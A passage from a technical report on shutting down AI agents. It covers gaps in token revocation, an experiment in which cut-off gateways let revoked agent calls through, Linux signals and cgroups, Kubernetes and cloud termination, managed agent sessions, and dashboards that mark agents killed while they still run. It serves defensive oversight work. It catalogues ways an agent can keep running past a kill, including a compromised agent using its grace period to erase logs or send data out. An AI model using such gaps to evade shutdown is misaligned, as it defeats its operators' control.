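| Code 204 under Global Token Revocation | The authorization server has accepted the request and started work | Whether it has finished, and whether access tokens still work |
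| Completion notice under Global Token Revocation | The authorization server has revoked the tokens and requires a new login | Whether gateways with their own copies have stopped |
| Acknowledgement of a test event | The stream can deliver messages | Whether a gateway would act on a real revocation |

Revocations are rare, so a week without events could mean either that nothing was revoked or that the stream is broken. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let the receiver request the test event in the last row to find out which. However, the test checks delivery only as far as the receiver, so it would have passed in the shop's data centre at noon.

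A transmitter may also pause a stream after a period without activity from the receiver. For pushed events, only the receiver's calls to the stream's management interface count as activity, so a receiver that accepts every event but never calls that interface can look inactive. The transmitter has to announce the pause and should hold events until the stream resumes, but it is allowed to drop some of them, which could include the shop's revocation.

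### An experiment with half the gateways cut off

Liu and colleagues tested the gap between acknowledging a revocation and enforcing it on 16 machines rented from AWS. Eight were gateways, spread across three zones of one region. The other eight ran the identity server and its database, two receivers, two services where the calls could take effect, a program that made the calls, and a program that created the fault. Each receiver was responsible for four gateways.

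The identity server was Keycloak, an open-source product with an experimental transmitter for Shared Signals. According to Keycloak's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)*, the transmitter saves every event before the user's request returns and retries failed pushes. The early stages of the path were therefore unlikely to lose a message.

Each test began with a real login session, which the experimenters ended by logging out. Keycloak sent a "session revoked" event to both receivers. After the gateways had reached the state planned for that test, the calling program made 225 calls under the revoked authority. Each call would create a file or a database row if a gateway let it through. Liu and colleagues counted these files and rows at the storage services rather than relying on the gateways' responses.

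The fault was a firewall rule on receiver B that blocked only the receiver's messages to its four gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the calls could still reach the gateways. This matters because a general outage might also have stopped the calls and made the revocation look effective.

Liu and colleagues ran 30 blocks, each with a normal test and a faulty one, and alternated which came first. After every faulty test they removed the firewall rule, let the gateways catch up and repeated the calls. The results were the same in every block:

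- With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 225 calls, and nothing appeared in storage.
- With the fault, receiver B replied with code 202 and stored the event, but its gateways let through all 112 calls that they received. The calls created 56 files and 56 database rows.
- After the repair, the gateways again refused all 225 calls.

Over the 30 blocks, 3,360 forbidden calls took effect. A second run on 16 newly configured machines gave identical totals.

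The same gateways refused the calls before or after the fault and allowed them only during it, which is good evidence that the failure lay between the receiver and its gateways. Receiver A's gateways refused their calls throughout.

The figure of 112 out of 225, or 49.78%, is much less informative, because Liu and colleagues had assigned the calls to gateways in rotation before the experiment began, and 112 of them went to the half of the gateways served by receiver B. If receiver B had served only one gateway, 28 or 29 calls would have got through, about 12%. The identical blocks show that the result is repeatable, but they aren't 60 independent samples of what happens in real companies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't estimate how often such a fault occurs in practice.

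The experiment also doesn't measure how long a revocation takes to work when delivery is normal. No calls got through under normal delivery, but they began only after the gateways had settled, so some might get through in the first seconds after a kill. Any emails accepted from the mail agent during that delay would add to those accepted because of a broken connection.

Liu and colleagues wrote the gateways themselves, so they repeated the test with Open Policy Agent, an independent program that decides whether to allow requests. They also used a different tool to cause the fault. The policy engine that missed the update allowed all 112 of its calls, and the other refused all 113. This test ran on only one machine, but it makes it unlikely that a quirk in their own gateways explains the earlier result.

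### The same fault with a live agent

In the main experiment, a program made a fixed list of calls. A real agent reads each result and chooses what to do next, so it might give up after a refusal or look for another route. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a set of benchmark tasks for agents that use tools. The agent used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model by the standards of late 2026.

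The agent worked on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. To end the agent's authority mid-task, the experimenters held back the result of its first tool call, logged the session out, and waited until both receivers had verified the event. Then they returned the result and let the agent continue.

| | Normal enforcement | Fault after the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
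| Runs with further calls | 17 | 18 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

When the gateway enforced the revocation, the agent made fewer than two further calls per affected run, and all of them failed. When a fault prevented enforcement, the agent made about 19 further calls per affected run. Sixteen of the 20 runs with the fault changed a file or a database.

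The two columns record different sequences of actions, because refusals cut the agent's work short while successful calls gave it reasons to make more. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the fault makes an agent eleven times as active. Many calls also had no effect, probably because the agent was only reading data. The agent performed poorly overall, passing the benchmark's check in only 4 of the 60 runs, which included runs with its authority intact. That weakens any conclusion about completed tasks but not the finding about effects, since an agent can damage a database without completing a task. A more capable agent could do more under the same fault.

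The mail agent might also fare differently from the fixed list if its loop retries each refused email through a different gateway, because it would eventually reach one of the four that still accept it. Cutting off half the gateways would then slow the mailing without stopping any of the emails.

### When a gateway loses contact

The gateways in these experiments continued to accept the old authority because they had received no instruction to drop it. Liu and colleagues point out that no protocol can notify an unreachable gateway of a change. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what a gateway does when it cannot be reached.

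A gateway that fails open keeps allowing requests during a network fault, so customers don't notice an ordinary fault, but the gateway also won't enforce a kill command given during one. If the mail agent's access token has an hour left, the four isolated gateways could let 9,000 emails through before it expires.

A gateway that fails closed refuses every request until it can reach the authorization server again. This stops the agent even though the gateway hasn't received the kill, but it also stops legitimate work, including the shop's order confirmations if they use the same four gateways. A failure of the authorization server could halt the mail at all eight, and anyone able to disrupt the connection could shut down the shop's email.

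Liu and colleagues compared these policies with others in a simulation of 1,000 gateways, where messages to a fifth of the gateways were suppressed. When gateways checked each request with a central service and refused requests if an error prevented the check, they lost a fifth of legitimate service. Allowing requests after such errors kept the service running, but the revocation produced no confirmation that an operator could check. Both policies required 600 messages per gateway.

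Another design pushed each revocation directly to gateways and let those that missed it recover it from their neighbours or from a shared log. It used about 8 messages per gateway and let through 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways polled a log every ten seconds. With half the gateways' messages suppressed, outdated calls rose only to 1.7, but messages rose to 9.5, which Liu and colleagues recorded as a failure because it exceeded the limit of 8.1 they had set beforehand. An operator who can accept one or two extra messages might reasonably disagree. The more serious limitation is that the design needs a second route to the gateway, and a gateway with no working route still has to fail open or closed.

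Failing closed also requires a gateway to detect that it has lost contact. In the main experiment, a gateway could not have distinguished a blocked connection from a day without revocations. The receiver could send each gateway a regular "still valid" message, and the gateway could refuse requests if no message arrived within a set time. With a 60-second limit, the four isolated gateways would let through at most 150 emails after the last message, and shorter interruptions wouldn't affect customers. A shorter limit would let through fewer emails but cause more outages when connections fail briefly.

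The operator can set different policies for different traffic. Refusing is the better choice for the mail agent, because a marketing email can wait an hour and a harmful one can't be recalled. Password resets come from a different program and are more urgent, so the shop could let the gateways accept them for longer. Liu and colleagues found no policy that suits every application, and suggest that high-impact work could pause until the receipts arrive.

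Receipts help even when the gateways fail open, because they show the operator where the kill hasn't worked. If four of the eight receipts are missing at 12:01, the shop can pause the agent's mail at the email provider, which stops those gateways' messages without reaching the gateways themselves.

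## Stopping the process and its cloud resources

Suppose all eight gateways refuse the mail agent. Its emails no longer go out, but its loop still makes 18,000 model calls an hour to write them. The cloud company still charges for the machine and its disks, the container still holds secrets, and the timer will start a new mailing in the morning.

Revocation also has no effect on work that needs no credential. If the agent has started a script that tidies the customer list on its local disk, the script can keep deleting entries because no outside service checks each change. To end local work, the operator has to stop the process, a group of processes, the container or the whole machine.

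### Asking a process to exit, and forcing it

An operator stops a Linux process by sending it a signal, a short message delivered by the operating system. The usual signal, SIGTERM, is a request to exit. According to the GNU project's documentation, a program can respond to SIGTERM by saving its state and deleting temporary files, but it can also block or ignore the signal. SIGTERM has no time limit. A well-written loop would stop taking customers from the queue, wait for replies about the emails it was already sending, and exit within seconds.

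SIGKILL ends a process immediately, and no program can handle, block or ignore it. GNU recommends it only as a last resort because the process can't clean up first. If SIGKILL arrives while the loop is waiting for the email provider's reply, the loop can't record whether the provider accepted the email. When the shop later resumes the mailing, that customer may get the email twice or not at all.

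Despite its name, the shell command `kill` only requests that the loop's process exit, because it sends SIGTERM by default. `kill -9` forces the process to stop.

Either signal goes only to the loop, so a script that the loop started can keep running as an orphan after the loop ends. If the loop was the first process in its container, however, Linux ends the container's other processes too.

### Killing a whole group of processes

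If the operator lists the leftover processes and kills them one by one, they can miss any that start after the listing. Linux solves this with control groups, or cgroups, which are sets of processes that the system manages together. Container software normally puts each container in its own group. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, writing "1" to a group's `cgroup.kill` file sends SIGKILL to every process in that group and any groups below it, and also handles processes that start during the operation.

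The operator can check the result in another file, `cgroup.events`. Its "populated" entry is 1 while the group or any group below it contains a live process, and 0 once none remain. The kernel maintains this entry, so it is better evidence than a dashboard. It does not cover a process that someone had already moved to another group. That move requires write access to files higher in the hierarchy, which a container should not have.

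Writing "1" to `cgroup.freeze` halts the processes without ending them. The freeze can take some time, and the "frozen" entry in `cgroup.events` changes to 1 when it is complete. Frozen processes keep their memory, and the operator can still kill them. However, anyone who can write "0" to `cgroup.freeze` can resume the agent from where it stopped.

A proposed addition to the kernel's documentation, *Documentation/cgroup-v2*, warns that write access to the freeze file gives control over every process in the group, even those the writer isn't allowed to signal, so neither the agent nor its sub-agent should have that access. A group stays frozen while any group above it is frozen, so it is safest to apply the freeze at a level that none of the agent's programs can change.

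### Ending a container

Many companies run their containers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and replaces containers across a set of machines. It runs them in Pods, which are units of one or more containers. When an operator deletes a Pod, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, Kubernetes marks it as "Terminating" and sends SIGTERM, or another stop signal that the container specifies, to the first process in each container. It then waits for a grace period, 30 seconds by default, before sending SIGKILL to any process still running. If the mail agent ignored the first signal and could still send email, it would send up to 150 emails in that time.

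A Pod may have a preStop hook, a command that runs before SIGTERM and uses up part of the same 30-second grace period. If the hook takes all 30 seconds, the loop keeps working normally during that time because it has not received SIGTERM, and Kubernetes then adds only two more seconds. If the program that manages the Pod on its machine restarts during the wait, the full grace period starts again.

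Kubernetes also stops sending regular incoming traffic to a Pod that is shutting down. This takes a web server out of service, but it doesn't stop the mail agent, which fetches customers from a queue and makes outgoing requests.

An operator in a hurry can set the grace period to zero and add the `--force` option. Kubernetes then deletes its record of the Pod without waiting for confirmation that the containers have stopped. A grace period of one second is usually better, because it is almost as fast and Kubernetes still waits for the confirmation.

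Deleting the Pod does not delete the machine, any separate disks, the secrets stored in Kubernetes, the timer or the supervisor. The supervisor will create a replacement Pod unless someone has changed its configuration.

### Stopping a machine or terminating it

Cloud companies distinguish between switching off a rented machine and deleting it. The table follows AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, which covers the virtual machines AWS rents out. The stop and hibernate columns apply to machines whose main disk is on EBS, AWS's separate storage service.

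| | Stop | Hibernate | Terminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Erased | Saved to the main disk | Erased |
| Main disk | Kept | Kept | Deleted by default |
| Additional EBS disks | Kept | Kept | Kept by default |
| Temporary disks in the host computer | Erased | Erased | Erased |
| Reserved public address | Stays attached | Stays attached | Detached, but still reserved |
| Starting again | Possible | Possible, with the saved memory | Impossible |

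AWS doesn't charge for a stopped machine, but it does charge for the machine's disks and reserved addresses. Terminating the machine doesn't necessarily end those charges. If the mail agent kept a copy of the customer list on a second disk, the shop could still be paying to store that copy a year after terminating the machine.

The same word can also mean different things at different companies. AWS calls a permanently deleted machine "terminated". Google Cloud's *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances* uses TERMINATED for a machine that a customer has stopped and can start again. Google's reset command doesn't work as a kill switch because it restarts the machine immediately, and the machine's state stays RUNNING throughout.

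A normal stop first signals the machine's operating system to shut down. Google Cloud allows up to 120 seconds for this, or 30 seconds on its cheaper Spot machines, which it can reclaim at any time. A mail agent that could still send emails would send at most 600 in 120 seconds. Customers can also enable a graceful shutdown, which gives running tasks extra time to finish before the operating system starts shutting down.

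According to AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance termination issues*, shutdown scripts or a hardware fault can keep a machine in the "shutting-down" state for more than a few minutes, and AWS forces termination only after several hours. AWS stops charging for the machine's use as soon as it enters that state, so programs may still be running after the charges stop.

AWS's *Methods for terminating an instance* lists two options, which customers can combine. The first, `--skip-os-shutdown`, skips the operating system's orderly shutdown, and an operator who wants to terminate a machine immediately needs this one. AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports skipping the operating system shutdown* (2025) recommends it when the data on the machine isn't critical, for instance because another machine has a copy. The second, `--force`, is for stuck machines, as AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports force terminate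 for EC2 instances* (2025) explains. With `--force` alone, AWS tries an orderly shutdown first and forces the machine off only after a timeout.

Termination protection blocks the terminate command until someone turns the protection off. If an engineer logs in to an AWS machine with an EBS main disk and shuts it down, AWS by default stops the machine rather than terminating it, so anyone with the right permission can start it again.

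### Sessions on managed agent services

On a managed agent service, the customer can't access the process or the machine, so it has to stop the agent by ending its sessions. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore runs each session in its own small virtual machine (a microVM). According to AWS's *Stop a running session*, the stop command ends the session instantly and cuts off any response in progress. The command requires the session's ID, so the shop needs its own list of sessions before the incident.

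A stopped session can start again. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* states that the next request with the same session ID reactivates the session in a new microVM. If the customer has set up session storage, the agent's files are still there. An order system that kept sending requests to the mail agent's session would therefore restart it without anyone deciding to.

AgentCore also ends microVMs automatically after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total, unless the customer has set other limits. The idle limit is little help against a runaway agent, because the agent's own code reports whether it is busy with background work. The mail agent could send 144,000 emails before reaching the eight-hour limit. Deploying a harmless new version doesn't help either, because existing sessions keep running the old code until they end, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle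 settings*.

Microsoft's equivalent, hosted agents in its Foundry service, has no command to start or stop a whole agent. Microsoft supplies computing power when a request arrives and withdraws it after 15 idle minutes. An earlier preview had manual controls, but Microsoft removed them in a 2026 redesign. The operator can still end a single session with the command described in Microsoft's *Stop a session*. Waiting for the session to go idle is not a substitute. According to Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions*, an idle session keeps its files for up to 30 days and resumes if a program refers to it again in that time.

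Deleting the session requires a separate command. According to Microsoft's *Delete a session*, the service returns the same success code, 204, whether it deleted the session or the session never existed, so an operator who mistypes the ID could wrongly conclude that the session was deleted.

Whether deleting the agent ends its open sessions depends on the service:

- **Amazon:** AWS states that a session remains valid until the customer deletes the AgentCore runtime, the resource that represents the deployed agent. Deletion should therefore prevent a session from resuming, but that rule doesn't set a time by which a busy microVM has to end.
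- **Microsoft:** Foundry has separate commands for sessions, and the cautious course is to stop and delete each one before deleting the agent.
- **Google:** According to Google Cloud's *Method: reasoningEngines.delete*, a request to delete an agent fails while the agent has "child resources", unless the operator sets a "force" option that deletes those as well. The project notes *Session Management for Vertex AI Reasoning Engines* quote an error message that names sessions as the obstacle.

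Google's sessions hold the context of past conversations, so deleting an agent with the force option can destroy the record of what it told people. A successful deletion also doesn't guarantee that the program has ended. In the forum post *Zombie Reasoning Engine stuck in restart loop after deletion*, a customer described an agent whose logs showed it restarting for hours after it was deleted.

Deletion may also leave related agents in place. When a customer destroys an agent, DigitalOcean, another cloud company, removes the agent's web addresses but keeps its knowledge bases, its custom models and the agents it passed work to. A sub-agent of the mail agent would also remain.

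### An abrupt stop or an orderly one

Designers of industrial machinery have long had to choose between stopping a machine immediately and stopping it in a controlled way. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 immediately cuts power to the actuators, the parts that make the machine move. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then cuts it. Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

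In software, using `cgroup.kill` or terminating a machine without an orderly shutdown is close to category 0. Deleting a Pod with a grace period resembles category 1. Freezing a cgroup resembles category 2, because the frozen processes can resume.

Cutting a machine's power isn't always the safest way to stop it. A heavy saw blade may keep spinning for some time without power, while a powered brake could stop it sooner. Stopping an agent abruptly can also leave its work half done. If the shop's refund agent is stopped after paying a customer but before recording the payment, the next run may pay the customer again. On AWS, a forced stop may lose or corrupt data, and AWS warns that in rare cases it can cause writes to disks after the stop.

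An abrupt stop also destroys evidence. SIGKILL erases the loop's memory, which holds the latest model replies and the list of emails in progress. A forced shutdown may also lose log entries that the operating system had not yet copied to disk, probably the ones from just before the kill.

An orderly stop relies on the program to shut itself down. A compromised agent could use a 30-second grace period to delete its logs or send a copy of the customer list elsewhere.

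An agent can hold up an orderly stop without intending to. *Runaway Agent Issue*, an AgentCore customer's complaint on GitHub, describes an agent that never finished because its error messages came back to it as new instructions. AgentCore tried to back up the agent's disk before ending the container, but the agent kept writing to the disk and the backup never completed. The session ran for about 58 minutes and cost $72.67. The customer finally blocked the agent's role from calling the model, which broke the loop within about a minute but also cut off every other session that used the role. This is one customer's account of a single incident, and it conflicts with AWS's description of the stop command as instant. Still, it shows why an orderly stop needs a deadline that the agent's own activity can't extend.

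The industrial categories concern power to the actuators, not to the controller, so the controller can stay on after a category 0 stop and record what happened. The shop can combine the two kinds of stop in a similar way, treating the mail agent's permission to send as the power to the actuators and its loop as the controller. It can revoke the permission abruptly and then give the loop 30 seconds to exit, since the agent can no longer send emails during the delay. The shop should also block the container's other network connections, or the loop could still send data to an address that doesn't require the revoked credential.

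If the shop suspects that an intruder controls the loop, freezing the group is better than letting it run for even 30 seconds on a disconnected machine, because the loop could erase its own traces in that time. After freezing the group, the operator copies the memory and disks, then kills the group without letting it run again.

Several other commands save evidence, each with a drawback:

- The signal SIGQUIT ends a process and, by default, writes its memory to a file called a core dump. The program can intercept the signal, so the method doesn't suit a loop that the operator distrusts.
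- Hibernation on AWS and suspension at Google save the whole machine's memory. Google Cloud keeps it for up to 60 days and can't suspend a machine that has a graphics processor (GPU) attached, which rules out many machines that run their own language model.
- Disks are easier to preserve. Google Cloud's *Delete a Compute Engine instance* explains how to delete a machine and keep its disks. On AWS, the operator has to change the default setting for the main disk or copy the disk before termination.

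Starting a hibernated or suspended machine to examine it also resumes the agent's loop from where it stopped, so investigators should disconnect the machine from the network first. A copy of the machine's memory can contain working tokens and customers' details, which is another reason to revoke every credential before making the copy.

### What remains of the mail agent

The table lists what is left after the shop has withdrawn the mail agent's permission to send. The entries apply if the agent runs under Kubernetes on an AWS machine that it shares with no other program. The commands are shortened and use invented names.

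| What remains | How to remove it |
|---|---|
| The timer for the morning mailing | `kubectl delete cronjob morning-mailing` |
| The loop, its container and the supervisor's order to replace them | `kubectl scale deployment mail-agent --replicas=0` |
| A script that survives the loop | Write "1" to `cgroup.kill` for the script's group |
| The sub-agent | `kubectl scale deployment mail-sub-agent --replicas=0` |
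| The key for the model service | Delete it in the model provider's account |
| Secrets stored in Kubernetes | `kubectl delete secret mail-agent-secrets` |
| Customers waiting in the queue | `aws sqs purge-queue` |
| The machine and its main disk | `aws ec2 terminate-instances` |
| The second disk | `aws ec2 delete-volume` |
| The reserved public address | `aws ec2 release-address` |

The actions in the first five rows are urgent because they end work that is under way or due to start. Setting the number of copies to zero makes Kubernetes remove the loop's Pod with the usual grace period, so the operator doesn't have to delete it separately. If the shop wants a copy of the loop's memory, it has to freeze the group and make the copy before setting the number to zero.

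Deleting a secret from Kubernetes removes only the copy stored there and doesn't revoke the token or key.

The last four rows can wait for the investigation. Until then, the machine and its disks cost money but may hold the only record of what the agent did, and the queue shows which customers have yet to receive the mailing. The shop should list the agent's disks and addresses before it terminates the machine, because the machine's entry disappears from AWS's console shortly after termination, and the labels that linked it to the mail agent may disappear even sooner.

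## How an agent can be marked killed while it still runs

AWS removes a terminated machine's entry from its console only after the machine is gone, but other records can change too early. The mail agent's status record may show "killed" while its loop still sends five emails a second, because the record and the loop are in different systems that may have no connection after the kill command. An operator who relies on the record will close the incident while customers are still getting mail.

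### Where a dashboard gets its status

The simplest status record is a database field. When the operator presses "kill", the dashboard's software writes "killed" in the agent's row and sends a stop command to the machine. If the software writes the field first and the stop command then fails, the agent is marked killed while it still runs, until someone corrects the field. If the software sends the stop command first and crashes before the write, a stopped agent stays listed as running. Even if both steps work, the field only records the agent's status at the time of the write, so it still reads "killed" when the supervisor restarts the loop ten seconds later.

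Another source is a heartbeat, a short message that the agent sends at regular intervals. If the mail agent sends one every ten seconds, the dashboard might show "stopped" after three missed messages. This detects a crash even when nobody has ordered a stop. Kelly, discussing heartbeats as a way to stop agents, adds that people notice a broken heartbeat immediately because it is in constant use.

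But an agent may still be running when its heartbeat is missing. Its connection to the dashboard may have failed while its connection to the email provider still works, or an intruder may have switched off the heartbeat and left the loop sending email. A heartbeat can also continue after the agent has stopped working, because programmers often send it from a separate part of the program that keeps running when the main loop hangs. Each heartbeat covers only the process that sends it, so the sub-agent needs its own.

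The dashboard can also check the infrastructure, for example by querying Kubernetes for a list of existing Pods. This is usually better evidence, since neither the agent nor the kill command writes the answer. However, the answer often comes from another record. Kubernetes keeps a central list of Pods, and a program on each machine, the kubelet, reports what is running there. If the kubelet loses contact, the list can't show what has happened on that machine since its last report. The list also can't show whether someone is using a copied token on a laptop.

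### The loop that compares orders with observations

The kill command writes the agent's desired state to a field, while heartbeats and queries give evidence of its observed state. A dashboard that displays that field as "status" therefore makes an order to stop the agent look like confirmation that it has stopped.

Kubernetes stores the desired state and the observed state separately. In a control loop, a program called a controller repeatedly compares them and acts to reduce any difference. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* describes the controller for a StatefulSet, a group of Pods with fixed names. If the operator asks for N Pods, the controller tries to keep Pods 0 to N − 1 alive, with at most one Pod running under each name.

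With the mail agent as a group of one, the controller would act as follows:

| Copies ordered | Copies observed | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| 1 | 0 | Starts a copy, even if an operator has just killed the last one |
| 0 | 1 | Removes the copy, and tries again if it is still there on the next pass |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing |

If an operator deletes the Pod without changing the requested number of copies, the controller replaces it and the agent comes back. Setting that number to zero makes the controller keep trying to remove the copy until it is gone, whereas a kill command that runs only once does not retry if it fails.

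The last row is safe only if the observation is correct. The controller counts entries in Kubernetes' list, so it does not count a running process that has no entry.

### Forced deletion on an unreachable machine

An operator can create that situation by forcing a deletion. Suppose the mail agent's machine loses its connection to Kubernetes at noon but can still reach the email provider, so the agent keeps sending email. After a timeout, Kubernetes changes the Pod's entry to "Terminating" or "Unknown" but doesn't delete the Pod automatically. If the operator orders a normal deletion, the entry stays in the list because the kubelet can't confirm that the Pod has ended.

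According to the Kubernetes documentation, only three things can remove the Pod's entry. The kubelet can reconnect, kill the Pod and report back. An administrator or Kubernetes can delete the machine's entry. Or the operator can force the deletion, which frees the Pod's name immediately, even if the process is still running.

After a forced deletion, the mail agent no longer appears in the operator's list of Pods, but the copy on the isolated machine still sends 18,000 emails an hour. The list matches the desired state if that state is zero copies. If it is still one copy, the controller starts a replacement with the same name on a healthy machine, and the two copies together send 36,000 emails an hour. According to the Kubernetes documentation, such duplicates can be disastrous for programs that store data, because each copy may act as the only one.

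Kubernetes describes a forced deletion as an assertion by the operator that the Pod will never again contact the others in its group. The Pod's entry is then removed from the list because the operator believes this, without anyone having observed that the Pod stopped.

The process in a Pod marked "Terminating" may have already ended. In a bug report at Red Hat, whose OpenShift product builds on Kubernetes, a Pod was stuck at "Terminating" because its machine wasn't running. But a live mail agent on an unreachable machine would have the same label, so the operator has to learn the machine's condition from another source. Kubernetes recommends deleting the machine's entry only after someone has confirmed that the machine is dead, for instance because it has no power. If only the network has failed, the operator should repair the connection or wait.

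In a public cloud, Kubernetes can check with the cloud company whether the machine still exists, according to notes published by hex108, a Kubernetes user. For machines elsewhere, hex108 suggests a tool that tries to reach the machine over the network and deletes its entry after it has been unresponsive for some time. This is a practical way to move work to a healthy machine, but it is poor evidence that the agent has stopped, because the fault that blocks the test may leave the agent's route to the email provider open.

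The shop rents its machine, so it can order the cloud company to terminate the machine even if the connection to Kubernetes is down. It should delete the entry only after the company reports that the machine has been terminated. Waiting for the network to recover is reasonable when the agent is healthy, but the shop can't wait that long to kill an agent unless it has already cut off the agent's mail at the provider.

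### Live tokens, missing entries and dead agents

A status record can correctly show that an agent's registration is revoked and still mislead people about whether its credentials work. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the documentation for software that manages agents' authority, lists the statuses ACTIVE, SUSPENDED and REVOKED. It calls revocation a permanent kill switch, and a revoked agent can't be reactivated or delegate authority. But the agent's existing tokens stay valid until they expire, so the dashboard could show REVOKED while the mail agent kept sending email for up to an hour.

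The "killed" label is true, but most operators would assume it means the agent's tokens have also stopped working. The dashboard could prevent this mistake by showing, next to the status, when the last known token expires.

An agent can also run without appearing in any list. LiveKit hosts agents that join online rooms to talk with people. In the forum post *Traffic routed to stale/ghost agent after deletion*, a customer described redeploying an agent several times during an outage in LiveKit's US-East region and then deleting every deployment. Both the command-line tool and the dashboard showed no agents, but when a user connected, an old agent still joined the room. When the customer deployed a new agent, the old one still took all the traffic. More deleting and redeploying didn't help. LiveKit's staff later said they had fixed the problem, and the customer confirmed it.

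This is one user's report, and the thread doesn't give a cause. But it shows why agreement between two displays can be weak evidence. If the command-line tool and the dashboard read the same list, any error in that list appears in both. The customer found the old agent because something was answering users. With no entry to select and delete, the customer needed the company to intervene.

For the mail agent, the shop should do the equivalent check by searching the email provider's log for every message sent from the agent's address or under its account. A search limited to known copies of the agent would miss an unknown one.

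The reverse error, showing a dead agent as running, does less direct harm. If the mail agent's machine loses power, a database field may show "running" for days. During an incident, an operator may spend an hour trying to kill an agent that no longer exists, or order a wider stop because the narrow one appears to have failed. The wider stop could halt the shop's password resets for no benefit. Heartbeats help catch this error because a machine without power can't send them.

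### What commercial kill switches change

Several companies now sell a control called a kill switch. The comparison below covers what each one changes, based on a support page from the identity company Okta; *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* from MuleSoft, which sells software that connects business systems; *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate* from the security software company CrowdStrike; and *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) from ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes.

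| Product | New work | Existing tokens | Running work | Process | Status record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | The agent can't get new tokens once an administrator has disabled three components | Valid until they expire, unless an administrator revokes them | Not stated | Not stated | The administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server |
| MuleSoft | The agent can't reach models through proxies that have the kill switch policy | Not stated | "Stops the agent from acting", but the only mechanism described is the block at the proxies | Not stated | The audit log records the quarantine, the agent and the person who ordered it |
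| CrowdStrike | A gateway cuts off access to chosen models and providers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated on the product page; other accounts conflict | Not stated on the product page |
| ServiceNow | In "enforce" mode, the trigger stops on the third day; the default mode only sends warnings | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | In "enforce" mode, the trigger becomes inactive |

A product marked "not stated" may still have the function. In their index of agents, Staufer and colleagues similarly use "none found" when they found no public information and "none" when they confirmed an absence. But an operator shouldn't count on a function that the vendor hasn't described.

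At Okta, an administrator has to disable all three components by hand. Okta's promise that the agent can't get new tokens applies only when all three are disabled, so an administrator who stops after the first could see the agent listed as disabled while it still gets tokens. Unusual behaviour doesn't trigger the switch. Okta plans to add automatic triggers, and until then it advises customers to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for responding by hand.

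The MuleSoft and CrowdStrike controls work mainly on the agent's access to models. Cutting off that access would eventually stop the mail agent, because it needs a model to write each email. But emails already written could still go out, and a loop with 200 of them ready would take 40 seconds to send them all. A local script would keep running, and a loop that could reach a model by another route would keep writing emails.

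MuleSoft's block also depends on the customer applying the kill switch policy to every model proxy, the checkpoint through which agents reach a model. A quarantined agent can still use any proxy that lacks the policy. The policy identifies an agent from details in its token, and the customer must configure the detection policy to use the same details. Otherwise, MuleSoft may block a different agent from the one it flagged. The feature works only with gateways that customers run themselves.

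According to MuleSoft's launch announcement, quarantine blocks the agent at every model proxy at once and makes neighbouring agents refuse its requests. The documentation limits the block to proxies with the policy and does not mention neighbouring agents refusing requests. The documentation is the better guide because it gives the conditions under which the block works.

Accounts differ on whether CrowdStrike's switch ends the agent's process. A CrowdStrike release summary (2026) describes a switch that terminates malicious agents and prevents them from running again, but a notice says the page may refer to unreleased features. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported at the 3 November launch that the working control blocked access to models. CrowdStrike planned to add termination on endpoints, the computers where agents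 run, but hadn't given a date.

Other accounts mostly support that report. A CrowdStrike blog post (2026) describes the switch as control over model access and a foundation for wider containment. The press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) describes termination in both the present and future tenses, and promises an audit trail of every action.

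The switch's scope is also unclear. *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) reports that a CrowdStrike executive told reporters a person could cut off agents with "surgical precision" or shut down all AI. But the product page still lists enforcement by type of agent as "coming soon". A customer can settle both questions by using the switch on one of two harmless test agents and then checking which processes are still running.

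ServiceNow's switch addresses a narrower problem, a misconfigured trigger that repeatedly starts an agent on the same record. A daily job checks for at least 25 records that have each set off the trigger at least five times in 24 hours. That means at least 125 runs a day, or 375 over the three days before the switch acts in "enforce" mode. The switch probably wouldn't catch a runaway mail agent, which could send 432,000 emails a day to different customers without using any record five times.

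ServiceNow's warning emails may falsely report a stop. The email for the third day has "Trigger inactive" in its subject line, and the documentation lists that subject for both modes, although ServiceNow never deactivates the trigger in the default mode. If the documentation is accurate, a customer could get an email headed "Trigger inactive" about a trigger that is still starting agents.

Vendors can document what a kill switch does to running sessions. MintMCP, which sells a gateway for agents' tool calls, has a switch that blocks all of an organisation's traffic through the gateway. According to its documentation, which includes the error message callers receive, existing sessions fail at their next request, with no grace period. An operator can quickly test this. The documentation is clear about what happens to calls through the gateway, but it covers only those calls.

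Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to stop 20 of 30 agents, but an operator also needs to see what the agent is doing to confirm that the stop worked. Twelve of the 30 had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a user reached a limit. For many business products, public information didn't make clear whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

### Labels based on evidence

A status record would mislead fewer people if it used four labels, gave the evidence for each, and showed the time of the last check. The dashboard should label the loop, the sub-agent, each token, the timer and the permission to send separately.

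| Label | When it applies | Example of evidence for the mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop ordered | Someone has stored the order, but no check shows that the part has begun to stop | The order, its time and the person who gave it |
| Stopping | A recent check shows that the part is shutting down but can still act | The sub-agent's Pod is in its grace period |
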